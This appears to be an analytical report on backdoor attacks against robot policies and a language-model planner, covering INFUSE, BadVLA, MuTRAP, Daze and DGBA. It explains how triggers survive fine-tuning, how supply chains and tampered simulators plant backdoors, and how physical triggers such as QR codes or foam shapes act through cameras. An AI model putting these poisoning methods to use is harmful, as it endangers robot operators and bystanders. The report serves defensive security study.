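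Their method, INFUSE, survived clean fine-tuning much better than BadVLA. They fine-tuned a clean model for several purposes and measured how much each part changed. The vision and language parts changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that handle joint positions and output movements. They then planted a backdoor only in the stable parts. After clean fine-tuning, its success rate averaged 95.3 per cent, compared with 31.7 per cent for BadVLA in the same tests. The average was 42.2 per cent when they trained the backdoor into the whole model, and 10.8 per cent when they trained it into the most changeable parts.

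Both papers define success as making the robot fail. Write S for the backdoored model's success at its proper task and C for a clean model's:

attack success rate = (1 − S with trigger / C with trigger) × (S without trigger / C without trigger)

In one test of INFUSE, a real arm had to knock over an object. With the trigger, a blue mug, in view, the backdoored arm succeeded 8 per cent of the time and the clean one 45 per cent. Without the mug, the figures were 44 and 46 per cent. The attack success rate was therefore (1 − 8/45) × 44/46, or 78.6 per cent. This rate can't exceed 100 per cent, and the second factor lowers it if the backdoor harms ordinary performance.

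Across three such tasks, INFUSE averaged 79.8 per cent on the real arm after clean fine-tuning. But even without the mug, the arm succeeded at these tasks only 28.3 per cent of the time. That fell to about 5 per cent with the mug. The mug clearly had an effect, but these figures don't establish that it made the arm perform a chosen movement.

The 1 per cent attack is better evidence on that point. Huang, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned one of their backdoored models on clean data for 5,000 steps, and it still completed the attacker's task in 73.4 per cent of triggered trials, down from 86.4. Its success at the proper task also fell, from 95.2 to 90.2 per cent, so part of the decline is probably due to the model becoming less capable overall. A buyer therefore can't count on ordinary fine-tuning to remove a backdoor, though it seems to weaken some considerably.

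### Fine-tuning services and add-ons

A developer without enough computing power may pay another company to do the fine-tuning. *BadVLA* assumes that this company is dishonest. It also assumes that the company can add training examples and change how the model learns from them, but can't alter the model's architecture or interfere after delivery.

Control over the learning process mattered in the experiments. When the researchers changed only the training data, adding examples that paired the trigger with random movements, the model failed every task even without the trigger, which any customer would notice. The full method avoided this problem. The study was a simulation and involved no real service or customer, so it does not show how easily a dishonest company could carry out the attack without being caught.

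Fine-tuning sometimes produces only a small add-on. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025), a Binghamton University study accepted by a major robotics conference for 2026, tests an attack on robots that get their plans from a large language model on a central server. Each robot adapts the shared model to its job with a *soft prompt*, a small set of trained numbers sent with every request. The attacker either supplies the data used to tune the soft prompt or tunes it directly, and has no access to the language model or the robot's hardware.

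Words trigger this attack, so camera images cannot set it off. When a request to a simulated kitchen robot included the made-up word "herical", the language model produced a plan that involved cutting someone's hand, with a 100 per cent success rate. The researchers also demonstrated the attack on a physical robot in their laboratory. Inspecting the shared language model would not have revealed the backdoor, which was entirely in the soft prompt.

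### A bought-in perception module

Some developers take only the image-processing part of a model from a supplier. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safety in Embodied AI* that every system using a shared vision component inherits that component's vulnerabilities.

BadVLA's training procedure suggests how a supplier could exploit this. The attacker first trains the perception module to produce a very different output when the trigger is in the image. The similarity between normal and triggered outputs fell from 0.98 to 0.21, where 1 means that the two point the same way. The attacker then keeps the module fixed and trains the rest of the model on clean data only. That part never trains on triggered outputs, so the robot moves incorrectly when the trigger appears.

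A buyer who kept a purchased module fixed and trained the rest of the model on clean data would unknowingly complete the attack. In BadVLA, however, one group did all the training, so it is still an assumption that the attack would work between two separate companies. A module supplier could also disrupt a robot more easily than control it. Making the robot accelerate, for example, would require some influence over how the rest of the model responds to the module's strange output.

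### Software updates

An update can replace the policy on a robot that has already passed its tests. In February 2026, the security group Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!) disclosed a flaw in the updates for robots from Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) explains that the robots can't verify that an update came from Unitree. A person with special access to a robot could use the flaw to overwrite its whole operating system.

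NIST's *CVE-2026-1442 Detail* (2026) adds that the flaw appeared to affect every robot Unitree then offered, but that there was no publicly documented way to insert an altered update without the owner's knowledge. VicOne has claimed that attackers could use the flaw to deliver poisoned models silently through Unitree's update channel, which goes beyond what the official record supports. An attacker would need a second weakness to do that, and neither the record nor the advisory describes anyone delivering a poisoned policy this way.

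### The access each attack needs

| Attack | What the attacker must control | What the attacker can leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL, SleeperNets, Q-Incept | Training data, while the policy learns | The finished robot |
| Republished policy | A copy of a released policy | The original training |
| Daze | The simulator | The rewards |
| World-model poisoning | Recordings that a world model learns from | The policy's training, instructions and rewards |
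| Trigger-word poisoning of shared data | Some of the demonstrations | The developer's computers |
| 1 per cent poisoning | A few demonstrations, the trigger's design and the training | The robot's instructions |
| INFUSE | The base model before release | The buyer's data and fine-tuning |
| BadVLA | The fine-tuning process | The model's architecture and deployment |
| MuTRAP | The data or tuning for a soft prompt | The main language model and the robot's hardware |

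An attack with a low poisoning rate can still require a lot of access. The 1 per cent attack alters very few recordings but requires control of the training, while an attacker who poisons a world model only needs to supply data.

### Incidents outside research

None of the studies, vulnerability records or news reports described above contains a confirmed case of anyone using this kind of backdoor against a robot outside research. Security researchers disclosed the LeRobot and Unitree flaws, and TeamPCP was after credentials.

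This doesn't prove that no such attack has happened. If a backdoored robot drove into a shelf, investigators might find no malicious program or sign of an intruder. They could easily attribute the crash to an ordinary perception error, especially if someone had removed the trigger by then.

### Why not simply hack the robot?

Anyone with this much access may have easier ways to do harm than poisoning a policy. Other flaws in Unitree's robots support this point. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes a Bluetooth attack that gives an intruder control of a robot and could spread from one robot to the next. *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, describes a flaw in the Unitree G1 EDU that lets an attacker on the robot's local network run any command with full privileges. An intruder with that much control could drive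 the robot directly, or install an ordinary program that watches the camera for a QR code.

This objection is convincing for attackers who already have access to the robot. It is much weaker for someone who contributes recordings or publishes a model, because that person can't log in to the buyers' robots and may have no other way to affect them. INFUSE's backdoor also survived separate fine-tuning for four groups of simulated tasks, so one released model could compromise robots trained for different tasks. The attacker could then wait months and trigger the behaviour by placing an object in front of the camera, even if the robot had no network connection.

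The Bluetooth attack can spread without the internet too, but a manufacturer can fix that kind of flaw with a patch. To remove a backdoor, the developer has to know it exists and then replace or repair the model.

A backdoor gives the attacker less control than a break-in. The publisher of a poisoned model can't choose who downloads it and may never learn whether the backdoor survived a particular buyer's fine-tuning. If the trigger is a common object, it may activate the backdoor early and expose the attack. A backdoor would be a poor choice for harming one particular robot with a known security flaw. It makes more sense for a patient attacker who wants to reach many robots and doesn't mind if the backdoor fails on some of them. Disconnecting a robot from all networks would block many of the easier attacks, but it wouldn't disable a backdoor already in the policy.

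## What the camera must see for a trigger to work

A robot's policy receives only a small, imperfect picture of what is in front of the camera. Light from a printed pattern passes through a lens onto a sensor, and software then shrinks the image. The remaining detail determines which patterns can work as triggers, how far away they can work, and how easily something else could set off the backdoor by accident.

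### From the wall to the policy

A camera with a 60-degree field of view takes in a strip of wall about 1.15 times as wide as its distance from the wall (2 × tan 30°). An object facing the camera therefore covers

width in pixels = image width × object width / (1.15 × distance)

This example uses a QR code 20 cm wide and an image 84 pixels wide, the size that Huang and colleagues' TurtleBot3 policy receives. It also assumes a 60-degree viewing angle, which was not measured from their camera.

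| Distance | Width of the code in an 84-pixel image | Width in a 640-pixel image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 m | 21 pixels | 158 pixels |
| 1 m | 15 pixels | 111 pixels |
| 3 m | 5 pixels | 37 pixels |
| 5.3 m | 3 pixels | 21 pixels |

The simplest QR code has 21 squares per side. Beyond about 0.7 m, the smaller image has less than one pixel per square, so neighbouring squares blur together. At the TurtleBot3 camera's original width of 640 pixels, this happens beyond about 5.3 m. Telling the squares apart reliably takes about two pixels per square, which halves both distances.

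Every QR code has three large squares in its corners that help a reader find it. At 1 m, each square is still about 5 pixels wide in the small image and might show up as a dark blob. The features that stay visible from farthest away are therefore the ones all QR codes share. By 3 m, the whole code is a greyish smudge 5 pixels across. A policy that receives images this coarse can only learn to respond to a coarse patch, and a shipping label or a ventilation grille might produce a similar one.

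Viewing angle shrinks the pattern further. A sign turned 60 degrees away from the camera appears half as wide, and a pattern on the floor can shrink even more. If a camera 20 cm above the floor looks straight ahead at a 20 cm floor patch 1 m away, the patch is about 15 pixels wide but only 2 or 3 pixels high. Huang and colleagues give the size of their floor patch in pixels but not in centimetres. It covered 16 by 16 pixels in training, so the printed patch was probably large or worked only at close range.

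Motion adds blur. The TurtleBot3 can turn at 2 radians (about 115 degrees) a second. A shutter open for a thirtieth of a second during such a turn would smear the small image sideways by about 5 pixels, the full width of the QR code at 3 m. Driving straight ahead causes much less blur. Shadows, glare and the camera's automatic exposure also change the pattern's colours from one moment to the next.

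Some robots use depth cameras, which record a distance at each pixel instead of a colour. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues used them on their real robots. A poster flat on a wall is as far away as the wall, so it should be almost invisible to such a robot, but a solid object such as a block of foam would stand out. The QR code in the hypothetical example could only work on a robot whose policy receives ordinary camera images.

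### What happens when the trigger moves

Most early backdoor experiments used the same trigger in the same part of the image for training and testing. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) showed that such attacks are far less effective when the trigger's position or appearance changes, as it does in front of a real camera.

In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) measured how much a trigger's position and size affect an attack. They attacked an object detector, a model that finds and labels the things in a picture but doesn't steer anything. They trained it to label every object as a person when a patch appeared in the top left corner. When they tried the patch at 144 positions across the image, the attack succeeded only about 4 per cent of the time on average. When the training patch was 50 pixels wide, success peaked at 87 per cent with a test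 patch of the same width, and fell with smaller or larger ones. They pasted the patches into the images digitally, so these drops came from position and size alone, not from light or blur.

*Detector Collapse* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested triggers in front of a real camera. Its backdoor disables an object detector by making it either report a large number of false detections or miss everything. The researchers recorded video at five positions between 1 and 5 m from the trigger and measured the share of frames in which the attack worked.

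| Trigger | Nearest | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard patch | 54.1% | 82.8% | 31.7% | 4.9% | 0% |
| Patch with a picture of a basketball | 53.9% | 90.1% | 39.6% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Real basketball | 53.7% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 86.7% | 40.5% |

Angle had a similar effect. Both the chessboard and the real ball worked in more than 90 per cent of frames from straight ahead. From the most extreme angles, the chessboard worked in about 16 per cent and the ball in about 59 per cent.

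This is good evidence that flat patches have a short range, but it doesn't prove that objects make better triggers. A ball looks round from every side, which few objects do, and the researchers also trained the ball's detector on more varied versions of its trigger. All three triggers did worse at the nearest position than at the second, perhaps because they looked larger there than in training, which would fit the results of Liu and colleagues.

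Varied training helps on a real robot as well. Huang and colleagues altered their patch's brightness and contrast during training and sometimes covered part of it. Without these and similar changes, attack success on the TurtleBot3 fell from 83.5 to 56.7 per cent, while clean performance hardly changed. A single fixed patch did worse still, partly because the robot's other sensor readings kept varying. The training only partly simulated changes in distance because, according to the paper's appendix, the software resized the patch and then returned it to its original size, which changes its sharpness but not the area it covers. The paper doesn't report success at different distances.

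Blur and noise may matter less than size and position. In tests on face recognition, *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) found that worn objects remained highly effective triggers despite blurring, compression and noise. But earrings were much weaker than the other six triggers, and their effect dropped considerably when they moved off the face.

*FIGhost* (2025), a study of traffic-sign recognition, found that larger triggers worked better and that the attack failed at long range, where the whole sign was too small in the image. It argues that the threat is still serious, which is reasonable for a vehicle driving towards the sign, because the vehicle will soon be close enough for the attack to work. In a large hall, the short range does limit the attack, because the robot must happen to pass near the trigger.

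### Kinds of visual trigger

Printed patches are the simplest kind of trigger, and their pattern may hardly matter. *BadDet+* (2026) used a plain blue square to attack detectors trained on traffic signs, then tried green, red, yellow and multicoloured squares. Attack success was very similar for all of them, though blue was often the least effective.

Everyday objects can also be triggers. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) describes earlier attacks on object detectors that used traffic cones and shop-bought T-shirts. The attackers who used cones only edited the training pictures digitally, but real cones still activated the backdoor.

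*Everyday Object Meets Vision-and-Language Navigation Agent via Backdoor* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used a yoga ball, a wall painting and a door as triggers. Its software agent follows written directions through photographs of real houses, and the attack makes the agent stop when a trigger is in view. The agent stopped every time for all three objects, in houses it had not encountered in training. The yoga ball still worked after changes to the pictures' brightness, contrast and colour. However, the 52 tests with the ball came from only 12 original instructions, which ChatGPT had reworded, so the agent approached the ball by at most 12 routes.

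The trigger can also be the state of an object. *FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot arm to fail when a cup was upside down, and suggests an open drawer as another possible trigger. The attack succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time with the cup at half, normal or double size, and moving the cup made little difference. With the cup upright or on its side, the arm failed about 10 per cent of the time, and some of those would be ordinary failures. The model had therefore learned to respond to the cup's orientation, not just its presence. Detecting orientation requires a reasonably sharp image. In the 84-pixel image above, a 10 cm cup at 1 m would be about 7 pixels high, which leaves little detail to distinguish its top from its bottom.

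Finally, a trigger can be a feature of the wider scene. An and colleagues used background features such as a potted plant, and mention that a person in a plaid shirt could also serve. *CIS-BA* (2025) relies on interactions between objects instead of the appearance of any single object. Its attacks on object detectors succeeded almost every time in real-world videos with varied light, angle and distance, and success fell by only 5 per cent at more extreme angles and longer distances. This suggests that an arrangement of large objects can remain recognisable when a small printed pattern would not.

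Some triggers involve no image. *STEPTRIGGER* (Zhang, Obidov and Yang, 2026) uses the feel of rough ground under a legged robot's feet, and *Silent Sabotage* (Obidov, Akki and colleagues, 2025) uses a sequence of the robot's own past movements.

### Triggers that belong to the scene

*Backdoors in DRL* (Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, distinguishes triggers by whether they could occur naturally. An *in-distribution* trigger is something the robot might encounter in ordinary training, testing or use, such as a certain arrangement of obstacles. An *out-of-distribution* trigger, such as an exact pattern of altered pixels, never occurs unless somebody adds it. An attacker may be unable to reproduce such a pattern through a real camera.

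Ordinary testing will not reveal an out-of-distribution trigger, but a program that looks for unusual inputs may notice it. Such a program is less likely to notice an in-distribution trigger, because the robot could receive the same picture in normal use. An in-distribution trigger is also easier to produce at a real site. But it can turn up during testing, where the robot's strange behaviour may lead the developer to reject the model. It can also activate the backdoor before the attacker intends.

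In one of the study's simulations, a three-wheeled robot car must reach a green circle and avoid a red one while teal blocks move around. The trigger is two blocks holding set positions around the car, such as one on each side. The backdoored cars went to the green circle in 98 per cent of normal runs and to the red one in 98 per cent of triggered runs. Every object in the triggered scene also appears in normal runs, so a search for foreign objects would find nothing.

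These triggers can be hard to train in. In a small grid world with scattered lava squares, the trigger was a certain shape made of those squares, and only 13.4 per cent of the backdoored agents learned to respond to it reliably. A simpler trigger, which altered all the numbers in the observation, worked for 53.8 per cent. The robot car was an exception, with 239 of 240 backdoored agents succeeding. An and colleagues found a similar difficulty with robot arms. On one group of tasks, an adapted version of BadVLA succeeded every time when the trigger was a white block of pixels, but only 11.2 per cent of the time when it was an object's state.

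The Johns Hopkins study calls its four simulations toy problems, and none of them uses camera images. They show that making a trigger easier to activate also makes early discovery more likely, but they don't establish how often activation or discovery would happen with a real robot.

### Would a trigger stand out at a working site?

Square codes are already common in some places where robots work, so staff there would have little reason to question another one. The Kiva warehouse robots that Amazon bought in 2012 navigated by barcode stickers on the floor, and Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot uses a printed marker to find its charging dock. Parcels and shelves also carry codes for people and scanners to read.

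QR codes are also so common that they make poor triggers for a robot whose policy uses low-resolution images. In the worked example, different codes look much the same beyond 0.7 m. A policy trained to accelerate at one code might therefore accelerate at many, and would probably do so in the first trial at the site. A policy with a 640-pixel image could learn to recognise a particular code at several metres. The QR code scenario is therefore most plausible for robots whose policies use sharp images, or at sites with few other codes.

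Getting a trigger into view may not require much access. He and colleagues consider an attacker who has a photograph of an object already in the building, and one who has a chance to put an object there. The first doesn't need to enter, because the robot will come across the object, such as a painting or door, by itself. In a public building, a visitor could bring an object or wear a shirt that acts as the trigger. Fewer people could do this in a locked warehouse, but employees and contractors still could, and a parcel's sender could have the trigger printed on it. These scenarios are hypothetical, because He and colleagues tested whether the agent responded to objects but not whether an outsider could place one unnoticed.

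### When something else sets it off

An attacker doesn't want look-alikes to activate the backdoor, but ordinary training methods don't always prevent this. *BEAT* reports that standard fine-tuning on a mixture of normal and triggered examples produced false activations on up to 80 per cent of inputs without the trigger. Training on pairs of images of the same scene, with and without the trigger object, improved a combined measure of missed and false activations by up to 39 per cent. Both results come from simulated homes.

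In one simulation by Ashcraft and colleagues, agents often carried out the hidden behaviour when the trigger was absent, particularly when they saw a similar pattern. The trigger was a sequence of colours on nine wall squares, each of which could have any of six colours. That allows 6⁹, or about 10 million, patterns, so the exact trigger should almost never occur by chance. Training the agents to behave normally in front of similar walls reduced the problem.

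If an agent also responded to every pattern that differed from its trigger in up to three squares, 11,446 patterns would set it off instead of one. The chance of setting it off in any one run would rise from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 880, and a tester who made 500 runs would have a 43 per cent chance of encountering the behaviour. A camera that blurs fine detail has a similar effect, because it makes different patterns look the same to the policy.

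A common object can serve as a trigger without causing constant misfires. When He and colleagues used a door as the trigger, their backdoored agent reached its destination in 65.9 per cent of ordinary trips, the same as an agent with no backdoor. They ran these trips in houses that didn't contain the trigger door but presumably had plenty of other doors. The agent must have learned something more specific than "door", although the paper doesn't report a rate of false activations.

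Even a low rate of false activations could matter on a working robot. A policy that receives 22 images a second processes about 634,000 in an eight-hour shift. If one in 100,000 falsely set off the backdoor, there would be about six false activations per shift, probably in bursts because successive images are nearly identical. A test on 300 independent images with no false activations would only rule out rates above about 1 per cent.

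None of these studies ran a backdoored robot for days at a working site and counted how often ordinary objects set it off, or measured how a steering policy's response to a printed trigger changes with distance and angle, as Zhang and colleagues did for object detectors. Without such measurements, nobody can say whether a backdoor like the one in the QR code example would stay hidden until the attacker used it, or whether an ordinary object would set it off in the first week and send the robot into a shelf.

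## Tests on real mobile robots

In early 2026, two research groups put backdoored policies on real wheeled robots and showed the robots a physical trigger. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues used Daze, an attack that works through a tampered simulator, and presented it at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. Huang and colleagues tested DGBA (diffusion-guided backdoor attack) on the TurtleBot3. Both groups trained entirely in simulation, so a backdoor learned from computer-generated images had to work through a real camera.

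### How Daze works without touching rewards

Daze relies only on the simulator's control over what happens after each action. Occasionally, the tampered simulator adds the trigger to what the robot sees. If the robot responds with the target action, the simulator discards the command and the robot continues from where it was. If the robot does anything else, the simulator replaces its commands with random ones for a while. Rathbun and colleagues call this robot "dazed".

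When the trigger is in view in this simulator, choosing to accelerate towards a wall never causes a crash, because the simulated robot doesn't actually accelerate. Choosing to steer sensibly makes the robot move randomly for a while, which often ends badly. The developer's own reward program scores these outcomes correctly, and the robot learns from the scores that accelerating is the better choice when the trigger is in view.

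The two-action problem from the comparison of earlier attacks illustrates the effect. At Start, the safe action is worth 9 and the target action, which ends the episode, is worth 0. When Daze is used and the trigger is present, an agent that picks the target action returns to an ordinary Start one step later, for a return of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. An agent that picks the safe action gets a random action instead. Half the time this is the safe action, worth 9, and half the time it is the target action, worth 0, so the average return is 4.5. The target action therefore has the higher return, even though Daze does not alter any rewards.

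With a discount factor of 0.99, the two values are about 98 and 49.5. The gap grows with the future reward at stake, whereas Q-Incept's margin in the same problem stays at 1. A task where mistakes lose a lot of reward therefore gives no protection against Daze, and may even help it, because random movement loses reward too.

The method requires random movement to be worse than the robot's own choices. Rathbun and colleagues make this a formal assumption and prove that, where it holds, an optimal policy always obeys the trigger and also does its proper task as well as possible. Such a policy is never dazed, so the tampering no longer affects it. The assumption fails in some places, such as the middle of an empty hall, where a robot loses almost nothing by wandering for a second. The researchers argue that the attack should still work if the robot can go on to places where wandering matters,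 and their experiments didn't depend on the assumption holding everywhere.

Wheel speeds vary continuously, so a robot in training may never hit the target command by chance. Daze therefore makes the period of random actions longer the further the robot's command is from the target, so that training can approach the target gradually. On a simulated one-legged hopping robot, the attack succeeded 25 to 40 per cent of the time with the shortest periods the researchers tried, and 86 to 98 per cent with the longest.

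In three standard simulated movement tasks, Daze succeeded 92 to 99 per cent of the time. TrojDRL managed 20 to 66 per cent and SleeperNets less than 8 per cent, even though both could read and change the rewards. Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt these two methods to continuous commands themselves, and they acknowledge that a better adaptation might succeed more often.

### The intersection and the waiter

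For the hardware tests, the researchers designed two tasks and built each one twice, in a simulator and in a real room.

In the intersection task, a TurtleBot2, a small wheeled research robot, approaches a crossing from the south while a second TurtleBot2 approaches from the east. The second robot follows a fixed program in which it stops for a random time, then either drives straight across or turns right. The first robot has to let it go before crossing. The first robot gets 200 points for reaching the far side and loses 100 for a collision, which also ends the run. It loses 5 points for each step it spends in the crossing too early and 5 for each step within 0.6 m of the other robot. The attack's target action is full speed ahead on both wheels.

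A robot that drives into the other robot therefore loses 100 points and forfeits another 200. This makes this test a much harder case than the simulated car in the Q-Incept experiments, where one wrong command did little harm.

The waiter task uses a Fetch, a larger research robot with an arm. The robot carries a red ball on a plate to a table 3 m away, and the run ends if the ball rolls off. The target action is to accelerate while turning sharply left.

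The policy in both tasks receives only depth images, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. It receives the last eight at once so that it can detect movement. The trigger is a small plus-shaped object in front of the camera. During training, the simulator slightly varied the object's position, size and apparent depth so the policy would also respond to a real object that didn't exactly match the simulated one.

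| Simulated task | Attack success with Daze | Average return with Daze | Average return with no backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 92.3% | 226.7 | 238.4 |
| Waiter | 93.2% | 392.7 | 441.3 |

Attack success here counts the moments when the trigger was present and the command came close to the target, not the runs that ended in a crash. The figures are averages over five training runs per task.

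The backdoor reduced the average return by 5 per cent at the intersection and by 11 per cent in the waiter task. The waiter's returns also varied much more with the backdoor (a standard deviation of 89, against 19 without), which suggests that some of the backdoored waiters were noticeably clumsy. A developer might blame bad luck in training and start again, but retraining in the same simulator would plant the backdoor again.

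TrojDRL scored 65.5 per cent on the intersection task and 5.4 per cent on the waiter task. SleeperNets averaged 74.5 per cent on the waiter task, with a standard deviation of 49 points, so it probably worked in some training runs and failed in others.

### Foam in front of a real camera

The researchers then loaded the Daze policies onto the real robots. For the trigger, they cut a plus shape out of foam and hung it from the ceiling.

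Without the foam, the TurtleBot2 crossed safely whether the other robot drove straight on or turned. When the other robot turned, the TurtleBot2 waited several seconds before setting off. With the foam there, it began to stop as usual, but once the foam came into view, it drove on and hit the other robot. Speed records from two runs, with and without the foam, show the same change. With the foam present, the TurtleBot2 drove forward fast and almost never turned.

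With no foam in view, the Fetch carried its ball to the table slowly and carefully. When it saw the foam, it immediately spun left, hit a wall and dropped the ball. Its speed records show a less striking contrast than the TurtleBot2's, because it drove forward in both cases and only its turning differed. It turned left almost all the time when triggered, instead of making the varied corrections that otherwise kept the ball balanced.

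The only hardware evidence for Daze is videos and speed records from a few runs. Rathbun and colleagues give no success rate for the real robots, so the figures of 92.3 and 93.2 per cent apply only to the simulator. A few successes are compatible with a wide range of true rates. Three successful runs, for example, could not rule out a rate as low as 37 per cent, because a robot that responded to its trigger at that rate would still do so in all three runs about one time in twenty.

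The tests also lacked a useful control. The researchers compared the backdoored policy with and without the foam, but they don't describe showing the foam to a real robot with a clean policy. A depth camera detects the foam as a solid object hanging close by, so a clean robot might react to it too. This hardly matters at the intersection, since a clean robot would be more likely to brake for an obstacle than to speed up. The waiter result is more ambiguous, because a robot might also turn sharply to avoid something in its way. The simulated results make a backdoor the likelier explanation, but a few runs with a clean policy would have settled the question.

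### A printed patch on the floor

Huang and colleagues used a TurtleBot3 Burger, whose policy combines a small colour image with 36 distances from a laser scanner. Their trigger was a printed patch on the floor in front of an obstacle. The backdoored robot should steer round the obstacle and reach its goal unless the patch is present, in which case it should turn left, turn right, drive straight on or stop, whichever the researchers had trained it to do. A sequence of photographs shows the robot driving forward over the patch and colliding. This is the closest real test to the QR code example, because a flat printed pattern captured by an ordinary colour camera triggered the forward motion.

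The laser scanner makes the attack harder because the policy uses its distance readings along with the image. An attacker can print a patch but can't choose the distances the scanner will measure when the robot reaches it, since they depend on the robot's position and direction and on what is nearby.

A simplified example shows why a single fixed patch can fail. Suppose the policy adds up evidence for driving straight on, and the robot drives on if the total is above zero. The patch adds 3, while an obstacle subtracts 2 when it is 1 m ahead and 4 when it is half a metre ahead. The patch therefore works at 1 m, where the total is 1, but fails at half a metre, where it is −1. If glare on the paper cuts the patch's contribution to 1.5, it fails at 1 m too. A real network doesn't simply add numbers like this, but there too a trigger that is only just strong enough in one situation will be too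 weak in another.

DGBA uses a diffusion model, a network that creates images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, to produce many versions of the patch while the policy is training. The altered training examples therefore combine many different patches with many different sets of distances. They share only a patch of this general kind on the floor, so training pushes the policy to respond to it whatever the other readings are. Because the variety was needed only in training, the researchers printed just one of the generated patches for the real tests.

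This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate it. When Huang and colleagues replaced the generated patches with a single fixed one, attack success fell from 83.5 to 43.4 per cent, which shows that many patches work better than one on a real robot. They attribute the drop to changes in viewpoint, lighting and background, not to the laser readings. None of their ablation tests (tests that remove one part of the method at a time) varied the distances while keeping the picture the same, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the scanner.

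### How often the TurtleBot3 obeyed

Unlike the Daze study, this one reports success rates from the real robot. Huang and colleagues also trained policies with three earlier attacks, giving each the same share of altered data and the same artificial changes in lighting and viewpoint. They ran everything with two training algorithms, PPO and TRPO, which use different methods to limit how much the policy can change in one update.

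| Attack | Attack success, PPO | Clean success, PPO | Attack success, TRPO | Clean success, TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not given | 91.1% | not given | 93.4% |
| TrojDRL | 34.5% | 85.6% | 43.9% | 82.5% |
| BadRL | 57.0% | 87.3% | 46.5% | 88.2% |
| SleeperNets | 21.3% | 88.7% | 11.9% | 87.9% |
| DGBA | 83.5% | 89.1% | 76.3% | 90.7% |

Clean success means that the robot reaches the goal without a collision when there is no patch. Attack success means that it carries out the target behaviour when the patch is present, whether that is stopping, turning or driving straight on. The 83.5 per cent figure is therefore not a collision rate. The paper doesn't break it down by behaviour, so the success rate for driving into obstacles could be higher or lower.

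Some of the successes could also be coincidences. A clean robot has to turn left or right to get round an obstacle, so a robot whose target behaviour is "turn left" will sometimes appear to obey when it is only avoiding a collision. The table doesn't show how often a clean policy did this, but the weakest attack, SleeperNets with TRPO, scored 11.9 per cent. If the researchers tested all the attacks on the same behaviours, coincidences can't have been much more common than that, and could account for only a small part of DGBA's score.

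The results tables don't give the number of trials. If 83.5 per cent is a simple share of trials, there were at least 79, the smallest number that gives that percentage (66 out of 79). With 79 trials, the margin of error would be about 8 points either way. DGBA's lead over BadRL with PPO, the best earlier result, is far too large to be chance. But the difference between DGBA's results with PPO and TRPO may well be chance, so these figures don't show that either algorithm resists the attack better.

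SleeperNets did surprisingly badly, given that it had succeeded every time in several simulated tasks. Huang and colleagues blame the variability of real images and the robot's safety controls. Another possible reason is that SleeperNets was designed for policies that choose between a few fixed actions. It also failed in Rathbun and colleagues' simulated movement tasks, where commands vary continuously and there is no real camera. But it succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time at their simulated intersection, where commands are also continuous. The main DGBA results cover only real-world runs, not the same policies in simulation, so it's hard to say how much of the loss came from the move to a real robot.

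### What made DGBA work

Besides using many patches, DGBA selectively alters the training steps in which the choice of action most affects the return, such as the last chance to turn before an obstacle.

| Version of DGBA | Attack success | Clean success |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, 5% of steps altered | 83.5% | 89.1% |
| One fixed patch | 43.4% | 86.0% |
| Altered steps chosen at random | 51.6% | 90.2% |
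| 10% of steps altered | 88.7% | 87.3% |
| 15% of steps altered | 89.4% | 81.6% |

Choosing critical moments to poison raised attack success by about 32 points. This seems to conflict with Rathbun, Oprea and Amato's explanation for BadRL's failure on the highway merge, that the most important moments are the hardest to poison. The difference may come from how Huang and colleagues tested their robot. They put the patch in front of an obstacle, where the choice of action matters most, so a policy trained on such moments was well prepared for the test. It might do no better than a policy poisoned at random steps if the patch were on an open floor, but Huang and colleagues don't report such a test.

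Raising the share of altered data from 10 to 15 per cent added less than one percentage point to attack success and cut clean success by almost six points. At 15 per cent, the backdoored robot reached its goal 9.5 points less often than a clean one. A tester with a clean robot for comparison could detect that gap with about 200 runs of each, compared with about 3,500 at 5 per cent.

### The two studies side by side

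| | Daze, intersection | Daze, waiter | DGBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | TurtleBot2 | Fetch | TurtleBot3 Burger |
| Sensors the policy uses | Depth camera | Depth camera | Colour camera and laser scanner |
| Trigger | Hanging foam shape | Hanging foam shape | Printed floor patch |
| Target behaviour | Full speed ahead | Accelerate and turn left | Left, right, straight on or stop |
| Robot's top speed | 0.7 m/s | 1 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
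| Setting | Walled area with a second robot | Walled area with a table | Route with an obstacle |
| Hardware evidence | Videos, speed records from two runs | Videos, speed records from two runs | Success rates, probably from 79 trials or more |

The speeds are each model's maximum, as specified by its manufacturer, and the robots may have moved more slowly in the tests. Even the Fetch at full speed is slower than a person walking.

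The Daze attacker needs much less access than the DGBA attacker, who must alter the training data and rewards directly. In Daze, the developer can write the rewards and run the training without interference. But the Daze policy used only one kind of sensor, and nobody has published how often the real robots obeyed the trigger. The DGBA researchers measured their attack's results on a real robot that also had sensor readings the attacker couldn't control. No published test has measured how often a robot trained in a tampered simulator obeys a printed patch while a laser scanner detects the obstacle.

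Rathbun and colleagues write that their hardware result is, "to the best of our knowledge", the first of its kind for reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues had posted their TurtleBot3 study a few weeks before. The two groups probably worked at the same time, unaware of each other, and it matters little who was first. Each group got a real robot to obey a trigger, and because they used different robots, sensors and attacks, the two results together are better evidence than either alone.

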